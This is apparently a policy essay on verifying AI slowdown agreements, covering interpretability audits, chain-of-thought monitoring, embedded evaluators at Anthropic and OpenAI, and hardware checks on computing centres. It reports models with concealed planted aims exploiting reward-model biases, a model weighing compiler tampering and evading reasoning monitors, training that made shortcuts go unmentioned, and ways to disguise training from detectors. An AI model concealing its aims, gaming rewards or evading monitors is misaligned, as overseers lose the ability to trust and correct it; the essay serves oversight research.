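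A circuit is a group of features that influence one another, and tracing it produces a diagram of the steps between one prompt and its answer. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activates one for Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reported that these diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Amodei wrote in spring 2025 that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. Even a complete diagram explains only one answer, so an inspector who knew how a model finds the capital of Texas would still not know how it decides whether to obey an order to shut down.

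### An audit of a model with a planted aim

Researchers can test these methods by giving a model a bad goal and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the goal of getting high scores from reward models, even where those scores are wrong. Reward models are AI graders that developers train to predict what people will prefer.

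The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on made-up documents that described these biases as real discoveries, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

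Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. They knew nothing about the aim or how the researchers had planted it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find it.

The successful teams used learned features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The features were useful partly because an auditor could start from an odd answer, see which features were active, and look for training documents that activated the same ones. In a later study of eight auditing techniques, the researchers also found a method that required no knowledge of the model's internals. When they had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it revealed the aim it had learned to conceal when speaking as the assistant.

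The experiment showed that auditors can find a hidden aim they know nothing about, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure does not show which of the two mattered. The training data also contained documents that described the biases in plain words. If an aim arose by accident from thousands of faulty training tasks, the data would probably contain no such documents.

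The test also covered only one model. Three successes in three attempts are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 37%, and that figure applies only to aims as easy to find as this one.

### Results from 2026

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from one model to 56. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked. The auditor is an AI agent, so researchers can give it different tools and count how often it succeeds with each.

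The agent did best with tools that used other AI models to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, without looking inside it. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful when it had to decide how to use them and what their output meant. How researchers had planted a behaviour also mattered a great deal. Models trained on made-up documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues had used made-up documents, so their result may make auditing look somewhat easier than it is.

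*AuditBench* provides a way to measure how often an audit fails, whereas the earlier evidence was a single encouraging case. This is more useful to an inspector than another successful audit would have been.

The most discussed interpretability result of the year came in October from Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the start-up Goodfire. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata thinks neural networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had assumed. He claims that most individual neurons have a single meaning and that people could feasibly label them one by one. In *AI #191*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the first reactions were exaggerated but called the result excellent news that makes the problem look substantially easier.

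If Cammarata is right, inspectors could eventually have labels for most of a model's parts, instead of for about 3% of its concepts. They would still have to find out how the parts work together. There is also reason for caution, because labels for features looked clear in small models but became vaguer when researchers checked them in large ones.

### The goal for 2027

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious in his forecast, saying he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. In September 2026, according to Infobae, he admitted that Anthropic still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models.

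The admission does not strictly contradict the goal. Doctors can detect most broken bones without understanding most of the body, and a company might detect most problems in a model if those problems left traces it could recognise. But Anthropic would also have to show that it was detecting most of them, and it can't easily count problems in the part of the model it does not understand. With 2027 only weeks away, there is little sign that it can show this.

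Amodei wants to gain time for interpretability, one of four areas that he thinks would benefit from a slowdown, as Brittney Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. But the parties would need good verification when the agreement starts, and interpretability would become good enough only after the agreement had lasted for some time, if it ever does. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, has said that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional).

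In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that they have largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now choose a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps. They would count a probe that catches some misuse using little compute as a success, even if nobody could explain the rest of the model. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, goes further. He sees interpretability as one tool among many and calls it "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*.

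Requiring specific tests seems better suited to an agreement in the next few years than requiring companies to understand their models, because nobody could say when a company understood its models well enough to comply. A treaty could require companies to run a particular probe on every agent and keep the scores. Inspectors could check that, but all sides would need to remember how little of the model a probe covers.

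### Written reasoning as a second window

Most frontier models now write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text without any special method or access to the weights, and another AI model can scan it for signs of misconduct. METR relied heavily on the chain of thought in the Hugging Face investigation.

A model's written reasoning can reveal a motive that its behaviour doesn't show. Google's Gemini 4 Argon once considered tampering with a compiler, the software that turns code into a working program. It decided not to because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. A tester who saw only the action would have recorded good behaviour. The reasoning leaves open what Argon would have done if it had expected nobody to find out.

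A model does not have to write down everything that affects its answer. According to Mowshowitz, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often evade monitors of that reasoning when it has an incentive to. Evading them makes it worse at hard tasks, presumably because it needs the written steps to solve them. Monitors will therefore probably catch difficult misconduct, such as a long attack, more reliably than misconduct that takes little reasoning.

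Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which the software mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

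Suppose, for example, that a model earns 1 point for succeeding through a shortcut and is penalized 1 point if its reasoning mentions the shortcut. An honest failure and an open shortcut both score 0, while a silent shortcut scores 1. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, but only the silent shortcut still earns the point, so training makes silent shortcuts more common.

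A monitor that could read only the reasoning of Google's model would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the accident and more than one in three after it. Yet anyone who judged the model by the shortcuts it discussed openly would have thought it had greatly improved. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research has criticised Anthropic for repeatedly making similar mistakes.

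This matters for OpenAI's proposed limit, since Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor a model. A count of alerts would be a bad measure of that. An inspector would need to know how the developer trained the model, especially whether any grader could see the model's reasoning and reward or punish its content. An agreement could forbid this kind of training, and inspectors could check the graders' settings and records. Google's case was an accident, so a developer's sincere assurance that it follows the rule would not be enough.

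### What a clean audit is worth

If auditors find a bad aim in a model and can confirm it, they have strong evidence against the model. They might confirm it by suppressing the features that seem to represent the aim and checking whether the misconduct stops. If they find nothing, the value of that result depends on how often the audit misses an aim that is there.

Suppose 20 of 100 models have a bad aim, and an audit catches 75% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound models. It flags 19 models, of which 15 are bad. It clears 81, of which 5 are bad, so the risk for a cleared model falls from 20% to about 6%. Now suppose the audit catches only 30% of the bad models. It flags 10 models, of which 6 are bad, so a flag is still a serious warning. But it clears 90, of which 14 are bad, so the risk for a cleared model is almost 16%. Inspectors would then learn very little from a clean result.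 If they did not know the audit's miss rate, they could not tell which case they were in.

Researchers can estimate the miss rate by planting aims in many models, as *AuditBench* does. To show with 95% confidence that an audit misses fewer than 5% of such aims, auditors would have to test 59 different models and find the aim in every one. No published method comes near that. The estimate would also apply only to aims like the planted ones, and nobody knows how closely these resemble aims that arise in ordinary training.

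A dishonest party could train a model against the audit. If it knew which probe the inspectors used, it could penalise the model whenever the probe gave a high score. The model might lose the bad aim, or it might represent the aim in a way the probe does not measure, much as Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts. Inspectors could keep some probes secret, but they would have to run them without letting the developer see how the probes work.

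### Access to the weights

Probes, features and circuits all require the model's activations, and an inspector has to run the model from its weights to record them. Companies guard their weights against theft, so OpenAI would not give its weights to Google for an audit, and neither company would give its weights to an inspector from China.

The inspectors could instead work on the developer's own computers and take away only their conclusions. They would then have to confirm that the weights they were shown belonged to the model the developer actually uses, and that the recording software had not altered the activations. The developer would also worry that a detailed map of the model's features and circuits might help a competitor build a similar one.

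Written reasoning avoids part of this difficulty because an inspector can read transcripts without access to the weights. But the company chooses which transcripts to provide, and companies often keep the full reasoning private, which is why METR needed special access to read GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company could also do the whole audit itself and publish the result, which would protect its secrets but again require its rivals to trust what it reports.

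## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors in the first step of Amodei's plan, can read training logs, internal forecasts and unedited transcripts that a company would never publish, and report their conclusions to the public. Rivals can then rely less on the company's own claims, but they must trust the evaluator.

### The terms of access

Amodei proposed that every frontier company give its evaluators desks, badges and company computers, and let them question its staff. The evaluators would help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. The company would have no editorial control over their reports, apart from a narrow right to remove secrets.

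About a month later, Anthropic began to put this into practice by giving a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

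METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

UA.News describes three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish without permission. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish the results. If a pacing agreement required only "independent evaluators", a company could comply by using evaluators whose findings it can block from publication. The agreement would therefore have to specify the level of access and the right to publish.

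OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. So far it has admitted outsiders for limited projects, including METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In another project, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR says they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified the fixes. A resident evaluator could test them the following week without waiting for another invitation.

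### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of what insiders can establish comes from a METR project that began before this arrangement and was separate from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work.

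METR's team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, also lists measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR knew these models only from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to them, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

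For its main estimate, METR compared how fast the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index rose before and after October 2025. They rose about 1.9 times as fast after that date. Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

METR's estimates, as Bot Mutiny reports them, depend a good deal on how one does the analysis:

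| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second range is wider because it also reflects the choice of models and the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. That range runs from almost no acceleration at Anthropic to progress nearly three times as fast as before. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or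 its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The evidence that AI did comes largely from staff reports. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the polls are at least compatible with an overall doubling. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

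Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's speed has risen from 1 to 2, it would have reached 1.2 without AI's additional help, so that help multiplies its speed by about 1.7. If AI's share were only half, the multiplier would be about 1.3. Both shares are consistent with the same benchmark scores, so the answer to the question that worries Amodei most depends on a subjective judgement about causes.

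The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a grader can check. METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain, and Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for its models. METR also concedes that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, and nostalgebraist similarly suspects that the company was merely catching up. But according to Brinsa, the newest internal models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a one-off jump. Access to the company therefore improved the evidence on this dispute but did not settle it.

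Access also changed the evaluators' minds. Thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and some of its members still disagreed at the end. The team found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but they were not confident about this because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave them more detailed information.

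### What Anthropic removed

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR reports that Anthropic left METR's highest-level conclusions intact but removed a majority of the most informative evidence for them. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on this material, but couldn't explain how.

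Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that an exact account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

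The argument is reasonable, because if one training method explains much of the acceleration, publishing it would help every competitor adopt it. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead could make the same redactions, and readers can't tell which motive is behind a particular one.

Outsiders can only partly check the arithmetic of the benchmark trend, and they can hardly check the judgement about bottlenecks at all. That judgement may matter more to a pacing agreement than the headline figure. Governments would have time to negotiate if a shortage of chips for experiments were about to halt the acceleration, but very little time if there were no such bottleneck. METR itself writes that the public must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

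The terms for embedded evaluators allow narrower redactions. They might not have let Anthropic remove an estimate of algorithmic progress, which is neither customer data nor legal advice and need not disclose a model's architecture. METR's first reports as a resident will show how broadly Anthropic interprets "certain model architecture details". A second evaluator could read the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR, which would make the result more credible without revealing the secrets.

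However, secrets are more likely to leak when more people can see them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but companies will take such attempts into account when deciding how much to show their evaluators.

### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two seemed plausible.

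METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was therefore literally true of that indicator but understated the result. Readers could not tell whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The uncertainty METR later found is wide enough that the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical significance.

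In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with access to both versions of the report could have noticed the gap, and this is probably the clearest success of inside evaluation so far.

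The dispute then moved to the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. On that evidence, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although the company wrote in its filing for a stock market listing only that it "may imminently meet" it.

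On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's report had some influence, though Anthropic was already close to saying the same thing. The filing also shows how much a company can still decide for itself when a rule depends on expectations.

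### Checking the training delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining and its 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would be good tests for its resident evaluators. Amodei said the company had put off pretraining until January to improve security and alignment, and he described the 14-day wait as an experiment.

To confirm that Anthropic had delayed a training run, an evaluator would need to know when the run would otherwise have started. The best evidence would be a schedule that Anthropic wrote before it decided to wait, together with its reservation of chips for the run. A schedule written afterwards would prove little. Even if there was an earlier schedule, the run might have started late anyway because the data or the software was not ready.

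The evaluator would then check that the run did not start early. A large pretraining run would show up in the computing centre's job logs and in saved copies of the model. Busy chips alone would not be suspicious, because Anthropic is continuing research on a smaller scale. The evaluator would look for one job that occupied thousands of chips for weeks, a set of smaller jobs that together did the same work, or further pretraining of an existing model under another name. Anthropic finished three unreleased models in about four months, so "next model" also needs a definition.

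Checking the 14-day wait requires different records. Anthropic could deny capability researchers permission to use a new model until the period ends, and an evaluator could compare the list of permissions with the log of requests to the model. If the rule exempts safety work, that log may not be enough. For example, a safety researcher could ask the new model to write 10,000 difficult programming problems during the wait, and a capability team could train the next model on them a month later. The new model's output would then have been used to build its successor, even though no one on the capability team used the new model during the wait. To detect this, the evaluator would have to trace where the training data came from.

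METR's staff could examine all of these records if Anthropic gave them the access it has described. Until an evaluator publishes the results of such a check, the public must rely on the company's own statements about both measures.

Even a confirmed delay may not slow AI much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week pause in training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the pause. This is plausibly because researchers keep finding better methods during the pause, so the training run that starts in January uses better methods than it would have in late November. An agreement that counted calendar days would credit Anthropic with a 42-day delay.

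Amodei might answer that six weeks of work on security and alignment can be valuable whatever happens to the forecast, but that depends on how Anthropic uses the time. As part of its autumn assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Of the checks METR could have made, this one bears most directly on whether a slowdown serves its purpose. Anthropic was free to refuse it and, according to Bot Mutiny, dropped it midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

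### Whether invited evaluators are independent

CNA reports that researchers and evaluators already worried that leading labs could influence independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to information. METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Even an honest evaluator could be too gentle under these conditions, by choosing the milder of two defensible wordings several times in each report.

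The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has objected to METR's ties to Anthropic. METR disclosed that a member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Few people can assess a frontier model, and most of their potential employers are the companies they assess, so similar conflicts will arise again. An agreement could require a waiting period before evaluators take jobs at companies they have inspected, though this might deter some of the best candidates from becoming evaluators.

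METR's finances are less open to criticism. It relies on donations and does not accept payment for evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although companies give it free access and tokens. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR could therefore probably survive without Anthropic's free tokens, but losing access to Anthropic's records would be far more serious.

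METR's published work is better evidence of its independence from Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised both the analysis and the staff survey behind it. In November, METR showed that the August report had understated the acceleration. The headline finding that the pace had doubled is weaker evidence of independence, because it agreed with what Amodei had been arguing since September. A sceptic could say that METR and Anthropic share a view of AI and were always likely to find it confirmed. That objection is hard to reconcile with METR's surprise at the result, but only someone who had read the redacted evidence could fully answer it.

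Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with an employee's access would receive an employee's volume of documents, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. But John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for.

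The difference in legal power seems more important than the difference in numbers. A bank cannot lawfully refuse to show its examiners a record they are entitled to see, or end the examination because it dislikes the findings. Anthropic admitted METR's evaluators by choice and could decline their individual requests during the autumn assessment. Amodei's proposed law would remove much of this weakness by making evaluators compulsory, but it would not by itself supply people who know what to look for. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

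### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much of what they know from staff, who can tell them which log to open or which experiment went badly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

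The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts may be partly right. A company can want its staff to work with an evaluator and still have good reason to dismiss someone who passes on information outside the agreed channels. It can also use a rule about channels to punish someone who told the evaluator something unwelcome. Outsiders can't tell which explanation fits without knowing what the researchers shared, what they were allowed to share, and how OpenAI treated similar cases before.

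Dismissing someone who has been in contact with evaluators could deter other employees from speaking to them, whatever the facts of the case. Suppose 20 engineers know that a company broke its waiting period, and each has a 10% chance of telling the evaluators. The chance that at least one does is 88%. That falls to 64% if a dismissal cuts each engineer's chance of speaking to 5%, and to 18% if it cuts it to 1%. The evaluators' physical access and formal rights would be the same in all three cases. An agreement could protect this contact by stating in advance that staff may tell evaluators anything relevant to compliance, through any channel, and by letting an outside body review dismissals that involve contact with evaluators.

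### What the Accord and the audit laws add

Until recently, outsiders worked in AI companies' offices only when the companies chose to let them in. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

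The Accord widens the practice from one or two companies to most of the leading American ones and sets a deadline. But the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards, and an auditor may have far less access than METR has at Anthropic. A firm that reads prepared documents once a year could count as an auditor. The commitment is also voluntary, though a signatory that misses the deadline would embarrass itself.

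Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that makes it the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These companies will no longer be able to choose whether to be audited. The requirement starts in 2028, about 13 months from now. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at the rate METR estimates, it will make about as much progress before the first audit is due as it previously made in two years. Annual audits would also be too slow to catch a breach of a 60- or 90-day waiting period as it happened, although auditors could find it later in the logs.

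None of these measures lets evaluators check a developer that isn't covered by them. METR's staff at Anthropic can learn what Anthropic is training, and perhaps hear rumours about its competitors, but they have no access to a competitor's logs. The six signatories are all American, and an Illinois auditor has no authority in a Chinese laboratory. An evaluator could confirm that Anthropic had completed a 90-day wait without knowing whether a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou had waited at all.

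## Monitoring declared computing centres

METR can read Anthropic's logs because Anthropic gave METR's staff access. China and the United States are unlikely to give each other such access, so the most developed proposals for agreements between rival states rely on checks of hardware. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and these chips are expensive, come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They must confirm that a party uses its declared facilities, the computing centres it has reported and opened to checks, as it claims. They must also confirm that it has no secret ones, which requires other methods.

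### Counting and locating the chips

Inspectors need a list of chips before they can check anything. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes starting the list at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so monitors could count the output, for example by filming the key machines. An international body would then enter each chip's serial number and owner in a directory and update it whenever someone resold or destroyed a chip. If a shipment disappeared on the way to the buyer, the last recorded holder would be responsible. The directory would not cover chips sold before it existed, and there were already hundreds of thousands of these in 2023.

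The inspectors also have to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways. Inspectors could visit each centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. States could start this immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors. Alternatively, inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies to messages from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could send signed replies from somewhere else. Shavit thinks owners with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but that most such attacks leave damage an inspector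 would notice.

Inspectors have to find out what a centre's chips are doing, because a chip count only gives an upper limit on what the centre can do, and that limit is very high. An H100, a common Nvidia training chip, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second. A centre with 100,000 of them could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for about 30 training runs of 10^26 operations each.

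### Measuring electricity

A chip that is training a model runs data through the model, calculates how each weight should change and then updates the weights. A chip that is serving customers only runs data through the model, so the current it draws from moment to moment is different.

Chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second, to recognise training without seeing any code, weights or data. Accuracy was about 98%, but fell to 43% when training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. The owner's software collects these readings, so it could replay old ones while the chip does something else.

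Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing, and could distinguish training from both running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A few months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had concluded that power use alone could not separate AI training from work such as climate simulation. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector could do so on this chip because it analysed rapid fluctuations in the current, not the total. These fluctuations revealed training through a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights.

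Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to hide training from their own detector. The best disguise mixed long stretches of ordinary running with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The detector detected this 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule to detect the dip. Their disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

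Even at 97% accuracy, a single recording can't prove anything, because each chip would produce 17,280 five-second recordings a day and about 500 of them would be labelled wrongly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector that raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive recordings looked wrong. The detector learned what permitted work looked like, without any examples of training, and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip produced one that often, a centre with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 an hour.

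The owner could also sabotage the detector while inspectors record the permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely. It still recognised undisguised training, so a routine test would not have revealed the fault.

A meter on the building's main power cable would be easier to install than 100,000 probes. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this and recognised at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. An operator who varied the amount of work in each cycle could hide up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught at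 least 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, this disguise roughly doubled or tripled the compute needed, and sometimes increased it further. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy per operation depends on the voltage, the number format and the data, all of which the owner controls. An owner could do the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the saved energy for secret work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out secret work equal to 116% of a chip's declared capacity (more than 100% is possible because secret work can use a faster number format). Re-running the declared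 work and imposing further restrictions on the owner reduced this to 5.9%. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s, the owner could still hide up to 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

### Limiting traffic between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by capping how much data groups of chips can exchange. Copies of a model that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other, but copies that are training together have to combine their results.

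Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a cap on traffic between servers using two servers with two chips each. In one comparison, the servers exchanged about a gigabyte a second during training and about 10 kilobytes a second while serving text. Generating images took up to 700 kilobytes a second, so a cap of one megabyte a second would allow all the ordinary uses they tried. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers train separately for 500 steps before combining their results. This reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the occasional bursts were still more than a hundred times the cap.

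The cap would be even more restrictive for a large model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so one full set of changes takes up about 1.34 terabytes and would take over 15 days to send at a megabyte a second. If a training step takes ten seconds, a developer using DiLoCo would train for only 83 minutes before each wait. Better compression would shorten the wait, and future training methods may need much less communication.

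In the prototype, the software that measured the traffic ran on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to fool. A treaty would need the cap to be built into hardware that the owner cannot bypass. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

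### Re-running samples of the training

A power meter or a traffic cap cannot show which model a company trained or on what data. Shavit's scheme is meant to establish both, and it works in five steps:

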